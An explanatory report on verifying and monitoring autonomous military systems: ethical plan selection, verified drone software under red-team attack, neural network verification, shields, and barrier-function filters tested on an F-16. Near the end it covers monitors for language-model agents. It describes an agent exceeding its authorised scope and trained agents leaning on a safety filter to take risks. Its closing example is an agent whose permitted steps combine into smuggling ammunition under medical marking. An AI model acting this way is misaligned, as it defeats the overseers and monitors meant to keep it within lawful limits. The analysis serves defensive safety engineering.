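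The ontology language, OWL, allows for facts that nobody has recorded. Suppose a rule requires that some vehicle be able to identify each constraint, and the file lists no vehicle for the hospital constraint. Instead of reporting an error, the software may infer that an unnamed vehicle can identify it. It may also conclude that two drones with different names are the same drone. The team is exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid both problems.

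The method depends on these assumptions, but it gives commanders a plan they can read. Brutzman and colleagues argue that only people can bear moral responsibility, so the people who deploy a robot must be able to foresee what it will do. They contrast such plans with reinforcement learning, where a system may put the reward for a mission goal above ethical behaviour. The dogfight scores in the previous section would allow this.

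### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

Mission graphs work when people write the plan in advance. In an emergency, a planning program may have to invent alternatives during the flight. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, studied how to verify the choice among them. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain how their system, ETHAN, works for an unmanned aircraft:

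1. The planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would break, such as avoiding collisions with people or obeying the Rules of the Air.
2. An ethical policy for the current context ranks the principles by importance.
3. A small decision-making program, the agent, picks the plan that is least bad under this ranking.

If an aircraft's engine fails and the agent must choose between a plan that ends in a crowd and one that breaks the Rules of the Air, it breaks the Rules of the Air. The researchers used model checking to show that whenever the agent picks a plan that breaks a principle, all the other available plans are worse. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that the tool for verifying this kind of agent checks the same code that will run in operation. The checking is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow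 the agent down.

The proof covers only what happens after the planner has labelled the plans. If the planner wrongly marks a route over a school playground as harmless, the agent will choose it, and the proved property will still be true. Dennis and Fisher also assumed that the aircraft behaves ethically in normal circumstances, because engineers would verify or test that part separately. The example property in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* is that the agent will eventually "believe" it has reached its goal, which is different from reaching it. Michael Fisher wrote in workshop slides that verifying the agent shows what it tries to do and why, not what the whole system does.

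Verification can also require a change in the design. Another robot simulated the outcome of each possible action and chose the action with the highest weighted score. To verify the robot, Dennis and her colleagues replaced the scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or the robot suffered it. Their proof therefore applies to the modified version.

Choosing the least bad plan is riskier for a weapon than for an aircraft with a failed engine. If every available attack is unlawful, the law of war requires the attacker not to attack. The verified property covers only the choice among plans that the planner supplies, so if "hold fire" is missing from the list, the agent will provably choose the least bad attack on the list. Engineers would also need to prove that every list includes "hold fire" until the moment of release. Once a missile is in the air and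 every option may harm someone, a ranking of harms becomes much more useful.

Other researchers have applied model checking directly to duties. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a drone case study in which Ghosh and Smith classed actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checked the drone's behaviour as its context changed. The method has the same problem, because somebody has to class each action correctly for each context. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues found no clear method for deciding where ethical requirements should come from or what form they should take.

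### Verified software on a helicopter

A correct plan does not help if an enemy hacker takes control of the drone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicles that resist such attacks. Researchers first worked on a small quadcopter and then on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

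They relied on two verified programs described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). The first, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. Its designers proved that the code does what its specification requires, which rules out common bugs that hackers exploit, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted memory. They also proved that one program can't read or alter another's data without permission. The second, CompCert, is a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. Its translation is proved to preserve the source code's meaning, so a compiler bug can't invalidate what engineers proved about the source.

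Kathleen Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the aircraft had two computers. One flew the aircraft, and its low-level code came from special-purpose languages that also generated the statements engineers had to prove. The other handled the mission and ran seL4 with two partitions. The first partition held everything critical, including communication with the flight computer and the ground station. The second held the camera software, which ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux. The researchers proved properties of the whole system, including protection against malformed and unauthenticated messages.

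A red team of hackers working for the programme then attacked it. According to DARPA, the red team could take over the vehicles remotely at the start of HACMS. Trustworthy Systems' project timeline, *SMACCM*, records that the helicopter had flown with seL4 on its mission computer by July 2015, and that in August the quadcopter carried a copy of Linux for the red team to attack. At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, which DARPA cites as a sign of how much the researchers trusted the software.

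*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, in which a helicopter flew its course autonomously while under cyberattack. The safety pilot never touched the controls. Rogue camera software and a virus from a compromised USB stick inserted during maintenance compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

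The result is impressive because the attackers started inside the aircraft, an advantage a real enemy would have to work for. It supports the claim that the partitions hold, although a failed attack alone shows only that this team didn't find a way through. The proof covers every program the attackers could have run in the camera partition. The attack complements the proof by testing whether engineers proved the right things about a real aircraft.

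This kind of isolation can't stop every attack. The helicopter would follow false satellite signals, for example, because they arrive through a legitimate input, the receiver, and don't breach any partition. The researchers also didn't prove anything about the law of war, so a drone with HACMS software could attack a hospital if its own commander sent the order through the proper channel. For ethical limits, the main value of this work is that it could protect a checker from a compromised program on the same computer.

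Fisher and colleagues attribute the programme's success partly to the decision to develop code and proofs together, instead of trying to verify existing code. Armed forces have a great deal of existing code, so they can more easily put a verified core under an old system than verify the old system itself.

### Bounds on a neural network

Proofs about ordinary software can rely on what programmers meant each part to do. A neural network has no parts designed for specific purposes, only many simple units whose weights come from training. Neural network verification tools therefore calculate the range of outputs possible for a range of inputs.

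Take a single unit that receives two numbers, a and b, and computes

y = max(0, 2a − b)

Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, 2a − b), where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, and noise could put a anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and b anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Neither is negative, so the max changes nothing and y lies in [0.5, 1.1]. A bound propagation tool repeats this calculation for every unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the final output. If the whole range is acceptable, the tool has proved the property for every input in the starting ranges.

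The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose the next unit computes z = y − a, and engineers want to prove that z is never negative. From the ranges alone, z could be as low as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But y is at its lowest when a is 0.4, not 0.6. Since y = 2a − b here, z equals a − b, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], so the property is true even though the simple method can't prove it.

A tool can fix this by tracking formulas in terms of the inputs instead of plain ranges, which gives the exact answer here. It can also split the problem. If it checks a in [0.4, 0.5] and a in [0.5, 0.6] separately, the lowest values of z are 0 and 0.1, and both halves pass. Splitting also helps when a unit's input could be either positive or negative, because the max behaves differently for each sign. But in the worst case each such unit doubles the number of cases, so fifty of them produce about 10¹⁵.

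The classic test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units in six layers, five inputs describing the two aircraft's positions and movements, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a verification method and ten properties for these networks. One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Checking took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The proofs cover the advice, but whether an aircraft that follows it avoids the collision also depends on how quickly the aircraft responds.

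### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property.

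The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas and splitting on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The organisers' baseline, a deliberately simple tool, solved 46%. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, though some problems for the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change. The competing teams voted on which problem sets belonged in the main track, so the 94% isn't the chance of success on a network from a real drone.

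Some tools also gave wrong answers. Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug, had 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner had one. A "proof" from such a tool therefore depends on a complicated program that nobody has verified. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate, simpler program could check them. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

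Most verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The organisers found that when an answer is very close to the limit of a property, it can change depending on the software that runs the network. An engineer who proves a property on a workstation would therefore have to add a margin before relying on that proof for a drone's onboard chip.

For image recognition, the usual property is robustness, meaning that no small change to the image alters the label. Researchers measure it with certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool proves that no change within a set size would alter the label. A size of 2/255 lets every pixel become two steps brighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose developers trained them specifically to be easy to certify:

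| Images | Size of change | Correct labels | Correct and certified | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained to be certified against larger changes are much less accurate. The network trained for changes of 8/255 mislabels 43% of ordinary images, so a commander would get a more predictable system that is wrong much more often. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square, though a distant truck may appear no larger to a drone. Finding the truck in the full frame is harder. The competition includes a simplified object detector for images 52 pixels square, but a high-definition video frame has more than 750 times as many pixels.

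For language models, the tools cover even less. One set of problems concerns medical chatbots and chatbots that must disclose that they are not human. In these problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. The tools verify only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters. Nobody has a comparable proof for a staff agent that drafts orders.

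### Robust and still wrong

Suppose a tool proves that the drone's network labels a certain image "combatant", and that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the label. This doesn't show that the person in the image is a combatant. Written out, the property is

label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ within 2/255 of x

The formula compares the network's answers with each other, not with the correct label. A network that labels every person "combatant" is therefore perfectly robust, and a tool would prove it immediately. If the network mislabels an image of a farmer carrying a shovel, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will also mislabel every slightly different version of that image.

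Certified accuracy is a better measure because it also requires the network's label to match the one a person gave the image. But the proofs cover only images close to the test images. No test image lies within 2/255 of what the drone's camera will record over a village next month, so the proofs don't apply there, and the share of certified test images is only a test result.

An image often doesn't show whether someone is a combatant. A shepherd with a rifle and a fighter with a rifle may look exactly alike from 3,000 metres. A network gives identical images the same label, so it must be wrong about one of the two men, and neither better training nor a proof can change that. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence about who is in the area or longer observation of what the man does.

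A better property to prove would be that the network never labels someone with raised hands "combatant", but engineers would first have to define raised hands as a set of pixel values, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the network. A promising way around this is to use a second network that generates images. One set of competition problems uses a generator that produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead at a chosen distance. The task is to prove that a network's estimate of the distance stays close to the chosen one for every image in a given range. Engineers could try the same with generated images of surrender. The proof would then cover only the kinds of surrender the generator can produce, and its training photographs may not include cases such as a wounded man waving a shirt from a ditch.

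Realistic changes are also much larger than those the tools can usually handle. Another set of problems covers camera movement, with shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a drone travels in less than a thousandth of a second.

### The case for and against

The best argument for verification is that it covers every modelled case, however rare. Test results from open country no longer apply when a drone starts fighting in towns, but a proof that covers towns holds however often the drone fights there. The proof also holds against an enemy who deliberately looks for the worst case, provided that case is in the model. When a proof fails, engineers can usually see from the counterexample what to repair, long before anyone builds the aircraft.

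Critics reply that the model may be wrong. In one set of competition problems, tools have to prove that a small quadcopter's controller keeps it stable. The model of how the quadcopter moves is itself a neural network that approximates the physics, so the proof would be about an approximation. Test flights cover only a few wind conditions, but the wind is real, which is why Charisi and colleagues recommend testing wherever real devices interact with the world. They also distinguish verification from validation, which means checking that the requirements are what people actually want, and no proof can establish that.

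The other serious objection is that a proof applies to one version. If engineers retrain the network or change a line of the release software, they have to prove the properties again. How much this matters depends on what changed. A model checker can search a revised mission plan in minutes, and a tool can try to prove the ACAS Xu properties again in a few hours. Engineers who change the core of an operating system may have to revise the proof by hand, but they can leave the core unchanged for years. The problem is worst for neural networks, because developers update them often.

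Military procurement is not ready for formal verification. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on undersea vehicles, Fasano and Silva (2026) found that traditional requirements mostly state what a system must do, and that the Pentagon's processes have no structured method for stating, managing and testing what a system must never do. They propose writing these prohibitions as formal requirements, keeping them fixed while the rest of the software changes, and checking every update against them. They didn't test the proposal on a real programme, but anyone who wants to keep proofs valid as the software changes would need something similar.

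### The four rules in a proof

Compliance with the area rule is the easiest to prove. Engineers can check the plan with a model checker, prove that the margin is large enough with a theorem prover, and show that the release software implements both. The result still depends on the assumed position error, the truck's top speed and the missile's flight time.

For the hospital rule, engineers can treat the list of hospitals as an input and prove that, for every possible list, the drone never releases a weapon whose damage radius reaches a listed hospital. The proof still applies when staff add a hospital. A model checker can also confirm that the drone never releases a weapon before loading a list or with a list more than a day old, but it can't confirm that the list is complete.

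For the surrender rule, engineers can prove how the drone uses its image-recognition score but not that the score is right. They could prove that the drone never releases a weapon unless the software has reported, within the last few seconds, at least 90% certainty that nobody in the danger area is surrendering. This would show that the drone follows the stricter of the two versions of the rule. But if the network wrongly reports 95% certainty that a man with his hands up is not surrendering, the drone can still kill him without violating what they proved.

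Nobody can prove that a drone obeys the proportionality rule without a definition of "excessive", but engineers can prove properties that any sensible version of the rule must satisfy. More expected harm should never turn a refusal into an approval, and more military advantage should never turn an approval into a refusal. The competition's new specification format can express such properties for a neural network because it can compare two runs of the same network, and one set of problems in 2026 tests properties of this kind on the ACAS Xu networks. The reversed inequality in the Dutch group's 2023 paper would have failed this check. The ethical governor's table passes it, even though the table allows any number of civilian deaths for a target at the highest level of necessity. To rule that out, engineers would have to add a property that sets a maximum number of deaths, and a commander would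 have to choose the number.

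## Runtime monitoring of aircraft and drones

Whenever engineers retrain a drone's neural network, they have to redo any proof about it. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by checking each action just before the drone takes it, whatever software proposed it. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describe such monitors as small components that check the output of an autonomous system too large to verify as a whole. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the monitor.

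### Reporting and enforcing

A monitor that only reports prevents nothing by itself, but investigators could use its log to find out where the drone was when it fired, and a commander could ground a drone that keeps setting off alarms.

Arkin's ethical governor was an early enforcing monitor. The simplest monitors of this kind block a forbidden action, while others replace it with the closest permitted one or hand control to a simpler controller that engineers trust more.

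Some monitors check an action only before it starts, so they miss later changes, such as a truck driving out of the area while the missile is in flight. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, ran 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots controlled by AI agents. Their monitor intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that filter actions in advance did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, the monitor reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, while the other methods could not detect the change. These robots were not weapons, but the result suggests that continuous monitoring can still miss many unsafe actions.

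### Rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor must decide whether to block an action based only on the history so far. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that halts a system just before a breach can therefore enforce only safety properties, whose breach always shows in a finite history, and not liveness properties, such as a duty to eventually report every engagement.

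Such a monitor may need very little memory. Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a certain file. A military equivalent would be "no weapon release after the operator withdraws permission". The monitor starts in a state called "permitted" and moves to "withdrawn" when the operator's message arrives, after which it blocks every release. It needs only these two states, however long the mission lasts.

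Some safety properties are still impossible to enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the actions a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
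- The system must answer every request within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this by halting the system, because it can't stop the clock when the answer is late.

A requirement that the drone report each engagement within sixty seconds is like the rule about requests. A monitor can detect a late report, but it can't make a jammed radio work. Engineers could instead enforce a rule like the login rule, such as "no further release while a report is overdue". The operator might still wait hours for the report, but the drone would not attack anyone else in the meantime.

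A monitor that observes one mission also can't enforce rules that compare missions. Schneider's example is information leakage, where whether a value reveals a secret depends on what would have happened if the secret had been different. A monitor can't enforce a rule against treating people as combatants because of their ethnic dress either, since it never observes how the network would have labelled the same man in other clothes. A limit on the average breach rate, like those in constraint learning, also applies to many missions together. Engineers have to check such properties by testing or proof.

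Basin and colleagues state that an enforcing monitor must stop every breach without stopping anything the rule allows. A monitor that works from unreliable sensor data can't do both. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, which is the logic behind a zero ceiling on civilian harm.

Several monitors that only block actions can together enforce all their rules, but monitors that substitute actions are harder to combine. If one monitor turns a drone left to avoid a border and another turns it right to avoid a hospital, each may undo the other's correction. Engineers then need a single monitor that searches for an action satisfying both rules.

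### Shields computed from a rule

A monitor that reacts only when the next action would break a rule may react too late, because a moving drone can't stop at once. A shield solves this by looking ahead. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, survey methods for computing shields from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always hold or must happen within a number of steps. The computation works like this:

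1. Write the rule, for example "the drone is always inside the area".
2. Build a model of the drone's states and actions and of how its surroundings can respond.
3. Treat the model as a game in which the drone chooses an action, the surroundings choose a response, and the drone loses if it breaks the rule.
4. Find every state from which the drone can avoid losing forever.
5. In each of those states, allow only actions that keep the drone in such states, whatever the surroundings do.

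Suppose a drone is three cells from the boundary and moving towards it at two cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it, and then it moves. If it speeds up to three, it lands on the last cell inside the area, which breaks no rule. But on the next step it can only slow to two, so it will cross the boundary. The shield therefore blocks speeding up. The drone can safely keep its speed, because it then has one cell left and can slow to one, reach the last cell and stop there.

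A pre-shield gives the drone's software a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the software choose and replaces any forbidden choice. Both work during and after training, so a drone can learn by trial and error without breaking the rule, as long as the model is right.

The main drawback is size, because a shield computed in advance needs an entry for each state the model can reach, and a model with a million positions, 36 headings and 20 speeds has 720 million states. Könighofer and others have also computed shields during operation, looking only a few steps ahead, but without a guarantee on how long each computation takes. According to the survey, this is suitable only where the system can safely wait for an answer. The patrolling drone can usually wait before release, but a ship's gun usually cannot.

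Where no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose chance of obeying the rule falls below a threshold. For a group of agents, researchers have used either one central shield that checks everyone's actions together or several shields that each cover part of the group. A swarm of armed drones would sometimes need a central shield, because two strikes on neighbouring houses might each stay under a casualty limit but together exceed it, and separate shields would approve both.

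*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to rules requiring that something eventually happen. A finite history can never show a breach of such a rule, so the shield makes actions that lead towards the goal more likely, and an operator can adjust how strongly. For instance, it could push a drone to return to a reporting point more often. The method requires a map of which states can follow which, and the researchers tested it only on a simulated robot moving around a grid.

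### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, keeps a simple, trusted controller ready behind a complicated one. Every command from the complicated controller passes through a switch. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, express the switch as a formula, which in words is:

command sent = proposed command, if the predicted result stays in the safe set

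command sent = backup command, otherwise

The safe set should include only states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft out of danger. If it also includes a steep dive 50 metres above the ground, the switch may hand over control too late for the backup to prevent a crash. Engineers have to verify the backup, the safe set and the switch, but not the complicated controller, which may be a neural network.

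The Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, works on this principle with a human pilot in place of the complicated controller. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

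The Air Force has flown Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving pilots' lives. This is better evidence than a staged test, because the emergencies were real and the system could take control of the aircraft. But to calculate a failure rate, investigators would also need to know how often the system failed to act when it should have and how often it took control unnecessarily. The task is also unusually well suited to a monitor, because terrain is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is nearly always better than hitting the ground.

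### Control barrier functions

A switch can be abrupt, because the pilot or software has full control until the moment it has none. A control barrier function limits commands gradually instead. In one dimension, the rule is that the drone may not approach the boundary faster than a constant α times its distance from it:

closing speed ≤ α × distance

With α = 0.5 per second and a distance of 100 metres, the limit is 50 metres per second. If the drone's software commands 80, the filter cuts it to 50, but it leaves a command of 30 unchanged. The limit falls to 20 metres per second at 40 metres and to zero at the boundary. A drone that always flies at the limit is 37 metres away after two seconds and less than a metre away after ten, but it never crosses the boundary.

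For more complicated limits, engineers replace the distance with a safety margin h that is positive when the system is safe, and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If there are several limits, each has one such condition, and the filter searches for the command that satisfies all the conditions and is closest to the proposed one. Hobbs and colleagues use this form for spacecraft.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can carry out the filter's commands. In the example, following the limit from 100 metres requires braking at 25 metres per second squared, about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity. A drone that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared needs 250 metres to stop from 50 metres per second, so it crosses the boundary even though the filter's commands are correct. If engineers lower α to 0.1, a drone flying at up to 50 metres per second never has to brake harder than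 5. This makes the guarantee easier to meet, but it can force the drone to fly more slowly than necessary. At 100 metres the limit is only 10 metres per second, although this drone could stop in time from about 30.

### Guardrails on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues built a filter called Guardrails that accounts for an aircraft's physical limits by simulating its escape maneuver. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, and published the results in 2026. They believe the test was the first use of a controller based on barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

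The filter repeats four steps during the flight:

1. Simulate a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position, in this case a level 180-degree turn.
2. Find the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path.
3. Calculate λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant that the engineers choose. λ is 1 when the margin is zero and approaches 0 as it grows.
4. Send the aircraft a mixture, (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command.

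Suppose λ is 0.5, the pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a forbidden zone, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft then rolls towards the zone at 20 degrees per second. If it keeps getting closer, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. The simulation is necessary because a jet turns so widely that a filter that looked only at the current distance could act far too late. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the turning radius is about 2.4 kilometres.

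A human pilot flew all the tests, although software can also fly the VISTA. There were 14 tests over five flights, and the engineers told the pilot to try to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed within it, bouncing slightly |
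| Geofence (a boundary in the air) | Flew at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | Stayed inside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and g-limit together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with small g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which is fair if small overshoots of the g-limit don't count as failures. The overshoots happened because the filter's model simplifies the aircraft's response, and an extra margin on the g-limit could remove them. The model also treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee applies to that simplified aircraft. Guardrails enforces only the limits that engineers give it, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow.

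If the fourteen tests had been a random sample, passing all of them would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 19%. They were harder than a random sample because a skilled pilot was trying to make the system fail, so they are good evidence that the filter can withstand bad commands. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle strong winds or false navigation signals. A learned controller might also find weaknesses that a human pilot would not, for instance by changing its commands many times a second.

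In the tests, the filter also began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which reduced the pilot's freedom. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limits, but they decided to leave the pilot more control.

### Bounding learned controllers in space

The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS programme, described by Hobbs and colleagues, went further by using the filter to check commands from learned controllers. It is unrelated to the shields in *Follow the STARs*. The programme used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to steer one or more small spacecraft around another to inspect it. A filter is worth having in this kind of mission because spacecraft can collide, as NASA's DART did in 2005 with the satellite it was meant to approach.

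The filter enforced 14 limits at once, including a minimum distance from other craft, a speed limit that tightens on approach, and a ban on pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues used barrier functions for most limits and a switch for those that barrier functions didn't suit, such as total fuel use. They tested the system in simulation and on laboratory drones that imitated the motion of satellites, but don't report a test in orbit. On processors suitable for spacecraft, the networks and most versions of the filter ran in well under two milliseconds, which is fast enough for this task.

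The researchers also compared different ways of training agents with the filter, and found that an agent can come to depend on it. If training doesn't penalise the agent when the filter steps in, the agent moves into risky states and leaves the filter to rescue it. This could be dangerous in an armed drone. If a monitor misses 1% of forbidden attacks, a drone that proposes ten in a campaign will get 0.1 through on average, while one that has learned to leave the judgement to the monitor and proposes 500 will get five through. Evaluators should therefore also count how often the monitor steps in, because a rising count can reveal this dependence before anyone is hurt.

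Operators can change, prioritize or switch off the limits during a mission. This is useful when circumstances change, but the guarantee covers only the limits that are still on. The researchers have not yet studied how well operators use the interface.

### When no safe fallback exists

All these methods assume that the system can do something safe when the monitor refuses a command. How long that remains true varies greatly:

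| System | Fallback action | How long it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolling drone before release | Hold fire and fly home | Until fuel runs low |
| Fighter near a geofence | Make a level turn | While there is room to turn |
| Inspecting spacecraft | Coast around the other craft in a closed ellipse | Indefinitely, in theory, without using fuel |
| Missile in flight | Divert to empty ground | Until the last few seconds |
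| Ship's gun under missile attack | Hold fire and launch decoys | A few seconds at most |

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. If a monitor wrongly refuses 1% of the shots it should allow, the patrolling drone loses one target in a hundred, while a ship attacked by ten missiles has about a 10% chance that its gun fails to engage at least one of them.

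Engineers also have to choose what happens when the monitor loses its data. If the drone's monitor loses its position signal, it can block every release. But on the ship, a gun that stops when its data fails may get the crew killed, while one that keeps firing may shoot down an airliner.

A better solution is to settle most of the question before the attack. Officers could switch the gun to automatic only when no civilian aircraft are nearby, and a monitor could restrict it to objects that fly below 100 metres and head straight for the ship. Airliners don't do that, so the monitor would rarely have to block the gun in a difficult case. But the gun would then ignore missiles that dive from high altitude, so the crew would need another defence against them.

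Engineers can preserve a fallback for the drone's missile by allowing the drone to fire only if the missile could divert to empty ground until, say, three seconds before impact. If the flight takes 15 seconds and a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment, this cuts the time in which nobody can prevent the harm by 80%. This fallback requires a missile that can change course, a working link or an onboard monitor that notices the bus, and nearby ground that really is empty.

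### The four rules at runtime

Instruments measure altitude, g-force and position many times a second, and physics predicts how they change when the aircraft manoeuvres. The F-16 tests therefore apply best to the area rule, although their guardrails kept the aircraft inside a boundary and the rule concerns where the weapon lands. A filter could steer the drone towards good firing positions, but the release itself needs a yes-or-no check on the predicted impact point. Both the filter and the check would still fail if an enemy fed the drone false positions.

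The hospital rule works in nearly the same way. A monitor can calculate the margin to every hospital on the list and use the smallest, just as Guardrails combines its limits. The list resembles the terrain map in Auto GCAS, except that hospitals move and open during a war.

Barrier functions don't suit the surrender rule. The filter has to calculate how the margin changes when the drone manoeuvres, and no equation relates a turn to a network's confidence that nobody is surrendering. The score can also fall from 95% to 5% the moment a man raises his hands, so the drone can't approach the limit gradually. That leaves a check at release, which holds fire if the score is too low, and a monitor that diverts the missile if the score falls afterwards.

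Engineers might use a second recognition network to check the first. If each network misses 1% of surrenders and their errors are independent, both will miss about one surrender in 10,000. But if they share a camera, glare or distance can cause both to miss the same surrender. If these shared failures make up a tenth of each network's misses, both will miss about one surrender in 1,000. Adding a different kind of sensor would help more than adding a second network that uses the same image.

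Besides enforcing a casualty ceiling, a monitor for the proportionality rule can refuse a release if the commander's estimate of the target's value is more than an hour old. This check has the same form as the ban on logins after a failure, because the monitor only has to track the estimate's age and block an action it controls. It would not catch a recent estimate that is outdated because the commander changed the plan ten minutes ago.

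## Runtime monitoring of language-model agents in military staff work

The monitors for the F-16 and the simulated spacecraft compare measurements such as altitude and distance with fixed limits. A language-model agent in a headquarters acts through software instead. It reads messages in ordinary language, such as evacuation requests and patrol reports, and responds with tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. A call might look up a unit's position, book a flight or send a file to an ally. The agent chooses the calls and their order, and a separate program, the executor, carries them out.

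Pentagon staff have already created more than 100,000 language-model agents, mostly for routine office work on unclassified networks, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. The agents in Agent Network, which Cameron Stanley described in June 2026, will instead continuously scan intelligence feeds and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses include predictive targeting.

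Militaries buy the underlying models from companies that update them on their own schedule. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, conclude that a military can't rely on retraining to control an agent, but it can control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on. A monitor at that interface keeps working when the vendor replaces the model, even if the new version exceeds its authorised scope more often, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

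### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Kekatos and colleagues designed their monitor around an imagined agent that organises medical evacuations under three rules:

- An aircraft that flies under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function.
- The agent may send a casualty's record only to facilities that belong to an agreement on sharing medical data, and it needs separate permission for each casualty.
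- Urgent casualties must be on their way within an hour.

The agent then makes four calls:

1. It requests the medical marking for an aircraft and receives it.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which a protected flight may lawfully take.
3. It amends the cargo manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description now mentions ammunition.
4. It orders the aircraft to cross the line.

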